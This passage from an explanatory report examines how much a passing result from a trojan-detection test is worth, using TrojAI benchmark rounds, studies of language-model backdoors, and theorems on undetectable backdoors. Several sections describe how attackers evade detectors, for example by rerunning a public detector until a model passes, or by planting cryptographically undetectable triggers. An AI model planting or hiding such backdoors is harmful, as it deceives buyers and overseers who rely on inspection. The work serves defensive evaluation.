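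4. Calculate how much each setting contributes to the tree's predictions, using Shapley values, a standard way of dividing a result among the factors that produced it.

The table shows some of the larger differences in accuracy, counting both trojaned models that the detectors flagged and clean models that they passed.

| Round | Group of models | Accuracy on the group | Accuracy on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
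| Recognising names in text, May 2021 | One of the word triggers | 47% | 90% |
| Object detection, August 2022 | Trojan makes the model mislabel an object | 67% | 89% |
| Image classification, September 2022 | Fewer than 15 classes | 76% | 87% |
| Question answering, August 2023 | One small architecture, TinyRoBERTa | 74% | 88% |

Two of these rows should interest the carmaker, because mislabelling an object is the failure it fears and its classifier may have only a few classes of sign. In the September 2022 round, the type of network could matter too. One team's detectors correctly classified 95% of the models built on ResNet-50, a standard image network, but only 67% of those built on MobileNet, a smaller network for devices with little computing power.

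Detection accuracy varied with training settings in many rounds. In August 2022, it was 94% for models on one side of a cut-off in training length and 75% for models on the other. The supplier chose its own training settings, and the carmaker may never learn what they were.

Other differences had little effect. In most rounds, changing the source dataset or choosing among well-known architectures shifted the detectors' accuracy by less than two percentage points. In February 2021, the photographs behind the signs and the type of network each accounted for less than one point. A detector does not necessarily fail as soon as anything changes, though a very strict reading of the sampling argument might suggest that it does.

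Some of these patterns changed direction between rounds, which makes it hard for a buyer to use them to correct a published miss rate. In the February 2021 image round, models with lower accuracy were harder to judge, but in September 2022 models with higher accuracy were harder. Results from the two object-detection rounds conflicted in a similar way. Reese and colleagues suggest that changes in the detectors and the datasets may explain this. A buyer with an unusually accurate model therefore can't tell whether to adjust the miss rate up or down.

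The study's evaluators did not vary all the settings independently, so an effect that appears to come from one may come from another. They also let the decision trees grow without a limit and scored them on data that included the models used to fit them. The trees' high scores, mostly above 95%, may therefore be partly due to memorisation. The differences in the table are more reliable, because they come from simple counts of right and wrong verdicts.

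### Trojans that seldom work

The evaluators used some of the rejected models to test whether detectors depend on the trojans being strong. They repeated two rounds with weak trojans.

For the question-answering round, the evaluators chose models that did well on ordinary questions but seldom gave the attacker's answer when the trigger was present. Most scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on questions with the trigger, and none scored above 0.6, whereas the official round had required 0.75. The evaluators then ran every detector teams had submitted by March 2024, using the clean models from the official test set for comparison.

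The AUC fell for most detectors, but the median fall was less than 0.05. Detectors with the best official scores did not lose noticeably more than the rest, so they had not simply been fitted to strong trojans. The result somewhat surprised the evaluators. One possible explanation is that trying to plant a trojan leaves marks in the model whether or not the trojan works well.

The language-model round gave a different result. The evaluators assembled 12 models that kept their general ability but in which every trigger had an attack success rate below 95%, and ran each team's best detector on them. Four of these detectors had a perfect AUC of 1.00 on the official test set. On the weak trojans, the four varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing.

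Twelve models are too few to measure how much each detector's performance dropped. But a detector that still ranked models almost perfectly would very rarely score close to 0.5, even on twelve models, so at least the worst of the four had probably become much less accurate. This could not be seen in the official scores, which were the same for all four.

The way a trojan is planted also seems to affect how easy it is to detect, sometimes more than how reliably the trojan works. In another experiment on the same language-model round, Reese and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The average AUC was 0.998 for trojans the evaluators had planted one way and 0.865 for those planted another way. The attack success rate mattered less. It was moderately correlated with the AUC in the first group and slightly negatively correlated in the second.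 A benchmark that reports only how often its trojans work therefore leaves out a factor that affects how easy they are to find.

### Trojans with different training

In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested three detectors for small language models on two kinds of model collection. Two of the detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, used trigger inversion, and the third was a classifier trained on summaries of a model's weights. The tests began with 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI's January 2022 round, half of them trojaned. The detectors caught 69% to 81% of the trojaned models and passed 83% to 100% of the clean ones.

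Yan and colleagues then made their own trojaned models, using two datasets and three types of trigger. With three detectors, this gave 18 settings. They trained some models in the usual way and others with one of two changes to the training intensity. Each change made the trojans harder to detect in 12 of the 18 settings. In the most extreme case, the weight classifier went from catching every trojan to catching none.

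The results for trojaned models with ordinary training matter just as much, because nobody had deliberately made those models hard to detect. PICCOLO had detected 81% of the trojaned models from TrojAI, but it detected almost none of the ordinarily trained ones in one of the new datasets. On the TrojAI figures, a pass from PICCOLO has a likelihood ratio of 0.19/0.96, or about one fifth. If the false-alarm rate stayed the same on the new dataset, the ratio would be about 1, and a pass would be almost no evidence that a model is clean.

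The experiment was fairly small. It used one architecture, RoBERTa-base, and measured how many trojans the detectors caught but not how many false alarms they raised on new clean models. The detectors and models are now old, but the experiment still shows that the same detector can have very different miss rates on two collections of similar models.

Yan and colleagues blame the way people build benchmarks. TrojAI's language models covered 197 trigger phrases and nine combinations of task and architecture, so the evaluators clearly tried for variety. But they chose training settings from the usual ranges, which make a trojan effective and keep training efficient. An attacker trains only one model, and so can use settings outside those ranges.

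### Tests on language models in 2026

Larger language models make the problem worse, because there are more kinds of trojan and fewer test models of each kind. TrojAI detectors had perfect scores in April 2024, but Reese and colleagues report that those in the larger round of October 2024 had an AUC below 0.6. Their cross-entropy was above 1.0, which is worse than they would have got by always answering 0.5. The two rounds differed in several ways, so the cause of the drop is unclear, but a buyer who had relied on the perfect scores would have been badly misled about the next collection of models.

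*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) shows that a test can reveal some kinds of trojan and miss others. The researchers trained open-weight models on 11 kinds of trojan at once and tried to expose them without looking inside the models. One method fed a model's output back to it as the next input, and the other repeated the same prompt, but only some of the 11 kinds ever appeared.

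The amount of training on a given kind of trojan was a poor guide to how often that kind was brought out. Trojans that leaked data made up about 90% of the training examples with triggers, but only 15 of the 23 trojans that the feedback method brought out. Another kind, with about 1% of the examples, accounted for three. A third kind appeared in two models under the feedback method and never under repeated prompts. The numbers are small, but a single miss rate for either method would be of little use to someone worried about one particular kind of trojan.

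The stage of training at which someone plants the trojan is a further difficulty. Most research trojans come from fine-tuning, a short period of extra training for a finished model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied language-switching trojans planted in the Gaperon models during their main training. Its analysis raises the possibility that such trojans work through the model's normal mechanisms for handling languages instead of adding their own. If so, detectors that look for unusual internal activity may miss them.

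This is a reason to test those detectors on trojans from the main training, but it doesn't prove that the detectors fail. A trojan that switches the output language is perhaps the kind most likely to reuse mechanisms the model already has, since the model needs them anyway, while a trojan with a stranger output might not reuse them.

The first step of the Microsoft scanner, which extracts memorised training examples from the model, may also fail for some trojans. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tried that step on a trojan with no fixed trigger phrase, which makes the model quote Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 extracted texts was related, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have activated the trojan.

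The trial covered only that step and one model. Still, a model can memorise a short fixed tag like the one in Microsoft's main test, but it may have nothing comparable to reproduce when the trigger is an attitude that users can express in thousands of ways. The scanner's 88% detection rate should not be applied to trojans triggered by such attitudes.

The paper's own method makes fewer assumptions about the trojan. It trains a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. The researchers tried it on four trojaned models of their own and four from other people, using the same 518 groups of test prompts each time. Prompts with the trigger stood out clearly in all eight models. This is encouraging because the models came from different families and different training methods were used to insert the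 trojans.

The result depends on which public model is used, though. For two of the trojans, the researchers replaced a public model from the suspect's own family with one from another family. Prompts with the trigger then stood only 3 to 4 standard deviations above ordinary ones, down from roughly 7 to 10. Related prompts largely disappeared from the top ten, where a person checking the model would look. A buyer who doesn't know which model the supplier started from may have to use this weaker version of the method. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and the researchers warn that trojans made for research may be easier to find than others.

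Hughes, Xing and colleagues take that last worry further in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. They planted trojans in a few hundred language models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and found it easy to tell that something was wrong with the models. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, changed by between about −7.5 and +10 percentage points. It had also become easier to get harmful answers from many of the models without the trigger.

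Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody would deploy such models, and that this kind of low-effort fine-tuning is an unrealistic stand-in for a real attack. If they are right, a detector can earn a high score by picking up damage that a competent attacker would not leave. The benchmark would then overstate how well the detector works on the models buyers receive.

Finding the trigger was much harder than noticing something odd. The best of three methods recovered it 42% of the time, and the other two never did. These figures are not miss rates, because an inspection can flag a trojaned model without recovering its trigger. But they suggest that even crude trojans can defeat part of a buyer's inspection, particularly if the buyer wants to see the trojan work before rejecting the model.

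### Wider benchmarks as an answer

Detector developers can reply that this is a reason to widen benchmarks. If a detector fails on a new kind of model, evaluators can add that kind to the next collection and developers can train on it. Yan and colleagues themselves recommend adding models with different training intensities to the collections from which detectors learn. Reese and colleagues report that teams learned to use earlier rounds and build detectors that covered more types of model.

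There is also some evidence that better detectors are less affected by differences between models. In the object-detection round of February 2023, the weaker teams' detectors were about three times as sensitive to the models' settings as the leading team's. A high score on a varied collection of models is therefore stronger evidence than the same score on a uniform one, because the detector has worked despite those differences.

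The weak trojans in question answering best support the reply. Nobody had tuned the detectors for trojans that mostly failed, but the detectors did almost as well on these. The many rounds in which the architecture or the source data made little difference also support it. These results count against concluding from the sampling argument that a score is worthless for models outside the collection it came from.

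But the cross-round tests support the reply less than they first appear to. Detectors became better at the kinds of model their developers had already met, as one would expect from a wider training set. This does not show that they became better at kinds nobody had yet added. The linear weight classifier failed on the new triggers of February 2023 even after years of increasingly varied rounds.

Widening a benchmark also takes a lot of computing time. Even a simple TrojAI image classifier took 5 to 10 hours to train on an A100, a powerful data-centre chip, so 300 would take 1,500 to 3,000 hours. Language models need far more computing power, which limits how many the evaluators can make. If they spread a fixed number of models over more kinds of trojan, each kind gets fewer models and the estimate of its miss rate becomes less certain.

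The reply is therefore strongest for small models doing familiar tasks, where evaluators can use thousands of examples and detectors have kept working despite several changes. For a model like the carmaker's sign classifier, a benchmark miss rate is a reasonable starting point if the carmaker uses the results for similar networks and triggers instead of the overall average. For large language models, scores fell from perfect to an AUC below 0.6 between two rounds, so there is little reason to apply a miss rate from one collection to another. Even the carmaker must still judge how likely its supplier would be to plant a kind of trojan that the evaluators had thought of, and allow in its calculation for a kind they had not.

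## The view that an attacker who knows the detector voids the score

The carmaker could allow for unfamiliar trojans by assuming a miss rate somewhat above the published one. That would not be enough if the supplier were an adaptive attacker, who can run a public detector on a finished model and deliver the model only if it passes.

Suppose every trojaned model on offer comes from a supplier who has made sure it passes the detector. The detector's miss rate on those models is then 100%, whatever it was on the benchmark. The carmaker's detector flags 10% of clean models, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.90, or about 1.11. A pass therefore slightly raises the odds of a trojan, because the detector flags some clean models but no trojaned ones.

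A good benchmark score does little to prevent this. If the detector misses 15% of an attacker's trojans, and every attempt has the same chance, the attacker needs about seven attempts on average to get one that passes. (An attacker whose trojans the detector always catches would have to try another kind.)

Changes in training or trigger that nobody chose with the detector in mind may hurt it or leave it about as good as before, but an adaptive attacker keeps only the changes that defeat it. A wider benchmark doesn't solve this problem, because once developers publish the improved detector, the attacker can run it too. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) mentions recent trojans in modern image classifiers that withstood several defences in tests.

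A sufficiently good detector might work even against attackers who know it. Several groups of theorists have studied this, and their answers depend on what the attacker controls and what the detector can examine.

### A guarantee against every attack

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, treat detection as a game that begins with a fair coin. If the coin lands one way, all $N$ training examples come from a distribution of clean data, $P_0$. If it lands the other way, the attacker replaces each example with probability $\gamma$ by one from a poisoned distribution, $P_b$, so that the examples come from the mixture

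$$P_1 = (1-\gamma)P_0 + \gamma P_b$$

A standard training algorithm then produces a model. The detector receives the model and some additional clean examples, and has to work out how the coin fell. Its risk is the probability that it gets this wrong:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{false-alarm rate}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{miss rate})$$

Guessing has a risk of 0.5. The carmaker's detector has error rates of 10% and 15%, so its risk on the benchmark is 0.125. The fair coin resembles TrojAI's even split between trojaned and clean models.

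Pichler and colleagues call a detector "$\alpha$-error" if its risk is at most $\alpha$ for every pair of clean and poisoned distributions that the rules allow. This is a much stricter requirement than a benchmark tests, because the detector must keep its risk at or below $\alpha$ against the worst attack the rules allow, not just on average.

They compare four types of detector, which receive more and more information.

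| Type | What the detector receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The trained model and some clean examples |
| 1 | The training data and some clean examples |
| 2 | The training data and the exact clean distribution |
| 3 | The training data, the exact clean distribution and the exact poisoned distribution |

The carmaker's detector is Type 0. Each later type can do at least as well as the one before it, because someone who has the training data can train the model from it, and someone who has the exact clean distribution can draw as many clean examples as they like. So if detection fails for Type 2, it also fails for the carmaker.

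The rules must keep the poisoned distribution some distance from the clean one, or even a Type 3 detector could fail. Pichler and colleagues use the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. For a Type 3 detector, they prove that

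$$R \ge \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\gamma N}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_b)$$

With 1,000 training examples, 1% poison and a distance of 0.01 between the clean and poison distributions, the risk is at least 0.45. No detector could do much to detect poison that is almost the same as clean data. Pichler and colleagues therefore require a distance of at least $1-\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.001, the two distributions hardly overlap, which should make detection about as easy as it can be.

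Let the alphabet $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of all possible training examples, each consisting of, say, an image and its label. If the alphabet is infinite, no detector of Type 0, 1 or 2 can guarantee a risk below 0.5. For each detector, there are clean data and an attack on which it does no better than guessing, or better by only an arbitrarily small amount. This is true no matter how many clean examples the buyer collects.

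Digital images have a finite number of pixels and colours, so their alphabet is finite. For that case, Pichler and colleagues prove that a Type 2 detector can guarantee a risk of $\alpha$ only if the number of training examples satisfies

$$N \ge \frac{\ln 2\alpha}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{(\ln 2\alpha)^2}{4} + (\beta|\mathcal{X}|-1)\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the size of the alphabet. For a large alphabet, the right-hand side is roughly $\sqrt{\beta|\mathcal{X}|\ln(1/2\alpha)}$, so the requirement grows with the square root of the number of possible examples. The table gives their results for a risk of 0.1 and a $\beta$ of 0.001.

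| Dataset | Possible examples | Training examples needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| LISA (traffic signs) | $256^{307200}$ | $10^{369904}$ |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | $256^{784}$ | $10^{942}$ |
| Adult (census records) | over $10^{21}$ | $10^{9}$ |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | over $10^{13}$ | $10^{5}$ |
| Iris (flower measurements) | over $10^{6}$ | $10^{1}$ |

Of these datasets, only Iris, with 150 flowers, is large enough to meet its own requirement. The traffic-sign dataset would need $10^{369904}$ photographs, which nobody will ever have, so the carmaker cannot get a guarantee of this kind.

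The proof relies on an unusual kind of data. It spreads the clean data evenly over all possible examples and takes the poison from a random shortlist of $L$ of them. If the shortlist is much longer than the training set, the poisoned examples almost never repeat. Without repeats, they look just like clean ones to a detector that doesn't have the shortlist. The risk is then at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\exp\left(-\frac{N^2}{L-N}\right)$$

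With a billion possible examples, a shortlist of a million and a training set of 100, this comes to 0.495.

A carmaker's data are very different from this, because photographs of road signs are a tiny, highly regular part of the set of all possible images, and an image drawn uniformly from that set would look like coloured static. The rules also require only that poisoned data differ from clean data, so the trained model need not have a working trigger. The proof doesn't need an adaptive attacker either, because it draws the shortlist at random, without reference to the detector.

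Pichler and colleagues give a small example of a successful attack. The attacker knew which detector from a certain family the defender was using, and poisoned about half of 150 training points. This changed the classifier's decisions without triggering the detector.

They also prove a result in the other direction. A Type 2 detector with a risk of at most $\alpha$ exists whenever the number of training examples satisfies

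$$N > \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{|\mathcal{X}|}{\gamma(1-\beta)}\right)^2 \ln\frac{2|\mathcal{X}|}{\alpha}$$

With only ten possible examples, 10% poison and a $\beta$ of 0.001, about 27,000 training examples are enough for a risk of 0.1. The detector counts how often each example occurs and compares the counts with the clean distribution. Restricting the attacks can also make detection possible. If the permitted attacks let a detector learn from clean samples alone to recognise data from outside the clean distribution, then a Type 1 detector with enough clean samples does almost as well as one given the exact poisoned distribution.

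Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector must rest on explicit assumptions about the data or the attacker, and they accept that detection can work in particular settings. This is a strong objection to advertising a detector for all trojans, but a weaker one for the carmaker, who wants to know about one supplier's road-sign classifier and can accept reasonable assumptions.

### Trojans that no efficient test can find

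In Pichler and colleagues' game, the attacker can only tamper with data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a supplier who trains the model, as the carmaker's supplier did. In their example, a bank orders a loan classifier, and the supplier keeps a secret key. With the key, the supplier can calculate a tiny change to any loan application that makes the classifier approve it, and it could sell this service to applicants.

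They call a trojan undetectable if no efficient test does more than negligibly better than guessing at telling trojaned models from models that an honest training algorithm produces. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size. Every efficient detector must then flag practically the same share of trojaned and clean models. If it flags 10% of the clean ones, it also flags about 10% of the trojaned ones, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 0.90/0.90, or 1.

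The supplier doesn't need to know which detector the buyer will use, because such a trojan evades future detectors as easily as current ones. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to more kinds of model, and Bogdanov and colleagues proved a version that holds even against tests with unlimited computing power. The table shows what each result covers.

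| Result | Models | What the tester may examine | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Any classifier | Answers to queries | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Networks with one hidden layer of random Fourier features | Weights and training data | Lattice problems are hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Weights and training data | The planted clique problem is hard |
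| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated neural networks | Weights and architecture | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated language models | Weights and architecture | The same, plus a way to hide messages in ordinary text |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and other restrictions | All weights | None |

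A one-way function is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on such functions. The lattice problems concern short vectors in grids with many dimensions, and underlie encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The planted clique problem is to find a hidden, fully connected group in a large random network. Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard, but cryptographers have studied them closely. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that an efficient solution to the lattice problems would have consequences throughout modern computing.

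The theorem about any classifier is the broadest, but it covers only a tester who queries the model without looking inside. The carmaker has the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide this trojan from someone who inspects them, so weight analysis might find it. Trigger inversion would fail, because the paper proves that no efficient search can find an input on which the trojaned model and the original differ, even with the weights.

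In the theorems where the tester sees everything, the supplier runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a buyer who checked the algorithm and the data would find nothing wrong. But both constructions are very simple networks with a single hidden layer, whose random weights are never trained. A modern sign classifier has many layers, and training changes them all. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a trojan could survive further training.

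Another objection to the Fourier-feature trojan, from Bogdanov and colleagues, is that anyone can efficiently find small changes that fool these networks at least as well as the secret key does. The key therefore gives an attacker no extra power, and the buyer's real problem is that this kind of network is fragile even when it is clean.

Kalavasis and colleagues allow any training method, as long as the supplier obfuscates the network afterwards. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees that no efficient test can tell apart the obfuscated forms of two programs that are the same size and behave identically. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that honest suppliers also have reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting trade secrets or private training data.

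Their theorem depends on those honest suppliers because it compares trojaned obfuscated models with clean obfuscated ones. If no other supplier obfuscates its models, the carmaker can reject a model that looks obfuscated. Bogdanov and colleagues also consider this type of obfuscation far too inefficient for practical use.

Their own result avoids that drawback, and its undetectability needs no unproved assumption. It covers networks whose fixed random first layer reduces $n$ input values to $m$. The total variation distance between trojaned and clean models is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, so it approaches zero as $m$ shrinks relative to $n$. If the distance were 0.05, a detector that passed 90% of clean models would have to pass at least 85% of trojaned ones, even with unlimited computing power. The likelihood ratio for a pass would then be at least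 0.85/0.90, or about 0.94.

However, this trojan lets an attacker with the secret key change an input considerably while barely changing the model's output. The carmaker fears the reverse, a small sticker that makes the model read a stop sign as a speed limit. The theorem also requires that the layers after the first not stretch or shrink differences between their inputs too much. The supplier would have to deliver such a network, and the carmaker would have to consider it normal.

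None of these theorems covers an ordinary deep sign classifier whose weights the buyer can inspect. But they do show that no general principle makes trojans detectable, so a detector's developers can't argue that every trojan leaves a trace a better detector would find. Goldwasser and colleagues go further and advise anyone using a classifier from an untrusted party to assume it may contain a trojan.

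### Detection while the model runs

A trojan that no test can find on delivery does its damage only when somebody uses the trigger. At that moment the car has the triggered photograph as well as the model, and its software can check whether the model's answer to that photograph fits the rest of its behaviour. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, analyse this kind of detection for functions that answer 0 or 1. A class of functions, such as all networks of a given size, is "defendable" if a defender can reliably win the following game:

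1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from the class.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a trojaned function from the same class. It must give a different answer from the original on the trigger, but may differ from it on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. A fair coin decides what the defender receives, which is either the original function with a random input or the trojaned function with the trigger. The defender must say which it is.

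Defence is possible because the trigger is drawn at random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take two functions that differ on a single input, call one the original and use that input as the trigger. They could equally have called the other one the original, so the defender would have no way to tell which function the attacker had tampered with. The attacker must also choose the original before the trigger is drawn. Otherwise, they could start with a function that behaves oddly on the trigger and produce the "trojaned" one by removing the oddity.

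Christiano and colleagues prove that, with unlimited computing time, the best probability of winning that a defender can guarantee is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor" and $d$ is the VC dimension of the class. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, and it measures how flexible the class is. For neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion post from the Alignment Research Center, where the work was done.

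If $d$ is a million, the defender can be confident only if the trojan changes far fewer than one in a million answers. A rarer trigger is therefore easier to defend against in this game, although harder to find by testing the model beforehand. The defender trains several new models on small random samples of the suspect model's answers and takes their majority vote on the input. Each sample is small enough to have at least an 80% chance of containing no altered answer, so the new models tend to reproduce the original function. If their vote differs from the suspect model's answer, the defender rejects the input.

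The exact version of this defence takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that a faster one exists for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. For decision trees with uniformly distributed inputs, the defender only has to count the branches an input follows before it reaches an output. An unusually long path is suspicious because few random inputs follow one.

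But they also prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence exists for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. An attacker can change the circuit's answer on the trigger alone, and an efficient defender does only negligibly better than guessing, even though the trigger is random.

The carmaker can't count on a random trigger, because an attacker can choose a specific trigger, such as yellow sticky notes. ARC itself calls the restriction to random triggers artificial and suggests studying others, such as limiting the attacker's computing budget or letting the defender see how the attacker produced the model.

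Goldwasser and colleagues propose a run-time defence that works even if the trigger isn't random. It adds random noise to the input several times and averages the model's answers, so that slightly different inputs get nearly the same answer. It protects only against triggers that change the input by less than the noise does, and too much noise makes the model less accurate. It could protect against a trigger that changes a few pixels, but probably not against a sticker that covers part of the sign.

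Such defences could reduce the damage from a trojan that the delivery test missed, but they do not change how strongly a pass on that test indicates that the model is trojan-free.

### What a pass is still worth

A pass can be informative even if some trojans evade the detector. Banknote checks are useful even though a skilled forger could beat them, because many forgers are not skilled. A pass is worthless to the carmaker only if practically all the trojaned models it might receive would pass about as often as clean ones. The theorems show that some would, but not what share of real trojans would.

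Many attackers never possess the finished model. Someone who plants poisoned documents on the web, like the 250 in Souly and colleagues' experiment, does not train the language model that learns from them and cannot hold it back if a detector flags it. They could test the poison on a model of their own, but the target model might turn out differently. Goldwasser and colleagues also think that poisoned data probably cannot produce a trojan that is undetectable in their strict sense, because existing statistical tests pick up traces of it.

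Pichler and colleagues' theorem concerns poisoned data, but it only rules out a guarantee against all possible poison. A detector without that guarantee can still catch most of the poison that people actually use. The carmaker, however, is worried about its supplier. If it trusted the supplier and worried only about poisoned training data, a pass would keep much of the value it had on the benchmark, provided the trojans were similar to the benchmark's.

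To guard against a dishonest supplier, the carmaker could train a private version of the detector on its own collection of models and keep it secret, so that the supplier can't test a model against it before delivery. Pichler and colleagues hold that a detector should work even when the attacker knows it, because attackers can adapt to a defence but defenders can't adapt to an attack they haven't seen. This is a good rule for a published method that thousands of buyers will use for years, but a single buyer making one purchase may still benefit from secrecy.

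The carmaker would also have to keep the verdicts secret. If it returns flagged models and accepts replacements, the supplier learns something each time, and seven deliveries might again be enough.

A private detector also has no published score, so the carmaker would have to measure its error rates itself. If the private detector closely resembles a public one, it will probably miss many of the same trojans, and a supplier who has tested its model on the public detector will have a good chance of passing both.

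A tester can gain a further advantage by choosing what the supplier must build. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026), the tester is an authority that chooses the supplier's dataset and architecture, so it can pick those that best suit its detector. The researchers also tried their own adaptive attack against the detector, but they warn that they cannot rule out a better one. Some of their experiments used only two image datasets and one architecture.

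Keeping the detector secret does not help against trojans like those of Goldwasser and colleagues, because no efficient detector can find them. The buyer has to rely on their being difficult to make. The proven constructions require either unusual networks or an extremely inefficient form of obfuscation. A supplier of sign classifiers seems unlikely to use them today, though results since 2022 have steadily covered more kinds of network.

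Running a public detector before delivery takes no such skill. Anyone who can plant a trojan can probably also download a detector, so many attackers may be adaptive in this simple sense, even if few suppliers are attackers. The rarity of attackers lowers the base rate, which makes the carmaker more confident before it runs any test, but it doesn't make a pass more informative. How informative a pass is depends on what share of trojaned models come from people who ran a detector first, and someone who would sabotage a car's sign reader is likely to have been careful.

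Adaptive attackers weaken the evidence from an alarm less than the evidence from a pass. They don't deliver models that they have seen the detector flag, so a flagged model is either clean or from someone who didn't test it against the detector. If half of all trojaned models came from adaptive attackers, the detector would flag only half as many trojans, but the likelihood ratio for an alarm would still be about 4.

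A supplier can't have run a detector that didn't exist when it delivered the model. A pass from a later detector is therefore stronger evidence that the model is clean, at least if the new detector works differently from the old ones. The carmaker could keep the delivered weights and test them again whenever such a detector appears.

The buyer can also ask for evidence about how the supplier trained the model. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss cryptographic proofs that a supplier ran an agreed algorithm on agreed data. Such proofs would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, which the buyer could supply. Producing the proofs takes the supplier much more computing than the training itself, and they suit a supplier who only rents out computers. A carmaker that hired a supplier for its expertise may have no agreed algorithm to check.

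A pass is therefore still some evidence that a model has no trojan if the likely attacker could not test the finished model against the detector, directly or through repeated deliveries, and if no one could practically hide an undetectable trojan in that kind of model. Both conditions can hold when a trusted supplier uses untrusted data, or when an untrusted supplier faces a private detector and has only one delivery. The carmaker's model passed a public detector, which is some evidence against a trojan from a careless attacker but none against one from a supplier who ran the same detector first.

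## From an AUC to error rates at a decision threshold

The strength of a pass as evidence about a careless attacker depends on the detector's two error rates at the carmaker's threshold. The carmaker's calculation used a false-alarm rate of 10% and a miss rate of 15%. Those rates fit the published AUC of 0.95, but so do many other pairs, some of which give very different likelihood ratios.

### What an AUC of 0.95 allows

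The 10% and 15% come from a standard model of test scores. It assumes that the scores of clean models follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and that the scores of trojaned models follow another one with the same spread but a higher average. We can measure scores in standard deviations, with the clean average at 0 and the trojaned average at $d$. If we draw one model of each type at random, the difference between their scores has an average of $d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

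$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point $z$ standard deviations above its average. For an AUC of 0.95, $d/\sqrt{2}$ must be 1.645, so $d$ is about 2.33.

A false-alarm rate of 1% requires a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the clean average. By coincidence, this is also the average score of the trojaned models, so the detector catches only half of them. For a false-alarm rate of 10%, the threshold drops to 1.28 standard deviations above the clean average, and the detector catches 85%. The table adds two more thresholds for the same detector.

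| False-alarm rate | Trojans caught | Likelihood ratio, alarm | Likelihood ratio, pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 50 | 0.51 |
| 5% | 75% | 15 | 0.26 |
| 10% | 85% | 8.5 | 0.16 |
| 30% | 96% | 3.2 | 0.05 |

A strict threshold, which flags few models, makes an alarm strong evidence and a pass weak evidence, and a lenient threshold does the opposite. If the carmaker wants to rely on passes, it should choose a lenient threshold, but a threshold with a 30% false-alarm rate would flag almost a third of the models from honest suppliers.

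Real scores need not follow two equal bell curves. Suppose a detector scores nine in ten trojaned models above every clean model, but scores the rest just like clean models. Its AUC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Another detector gives every trojaned model a high score, but one in ten clean models has a natural trojan and scores just as high. Its AUC is also 0.95.

| Detector (AUC 0.95) | At 1% false alarms: caught, alarm ratio, pass ratio | At 10% false alarms: caught, alarm ratio, pass ratio |
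|---|---|---|
| Equal bell curves | 50%, 50, 0.51 | 85%, 8.5, 0.16 |
| Blind to a tenth of trojans | 90%, 90, 0.10 | 91%, 9.1, 0.10 |
| Misled by a tenth of clean models | 10%, 10, 0.91 | 100%, 10, 0 |

A pass from the detector that cannot detect some trojans lowers the odds of a trojan tenfold, whatever the threshold. A pass from the detector that natural trojans mislead rules out a trojan at the 10% threshold but barely changes the odds at the 1% threshold.

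The AUC does set some limits. At a false-alarm rate of $f$, let $t$ be the share of trojans caught. The ROC curve never falls, so it cannot be higher than $t$ to the left of $f$, and it cannot be higher than 1 to the right. The area under it is therefore at most $ft + (1-f)$, which means that

$$t \ge 1 - \frac{1-\text{AUC}}{f}$$

A detector with an AUC of 0.95 catches at least half of the trojans at a false-alarm rate of 10%. At a rate of 5% or less, the formula doesn't guarantee that it catches any. If 5% of clean models scored higher than every trojaned one and the rest scored lower, the AUC would still be 0.95, but every alarm at a strict threshold would be false.

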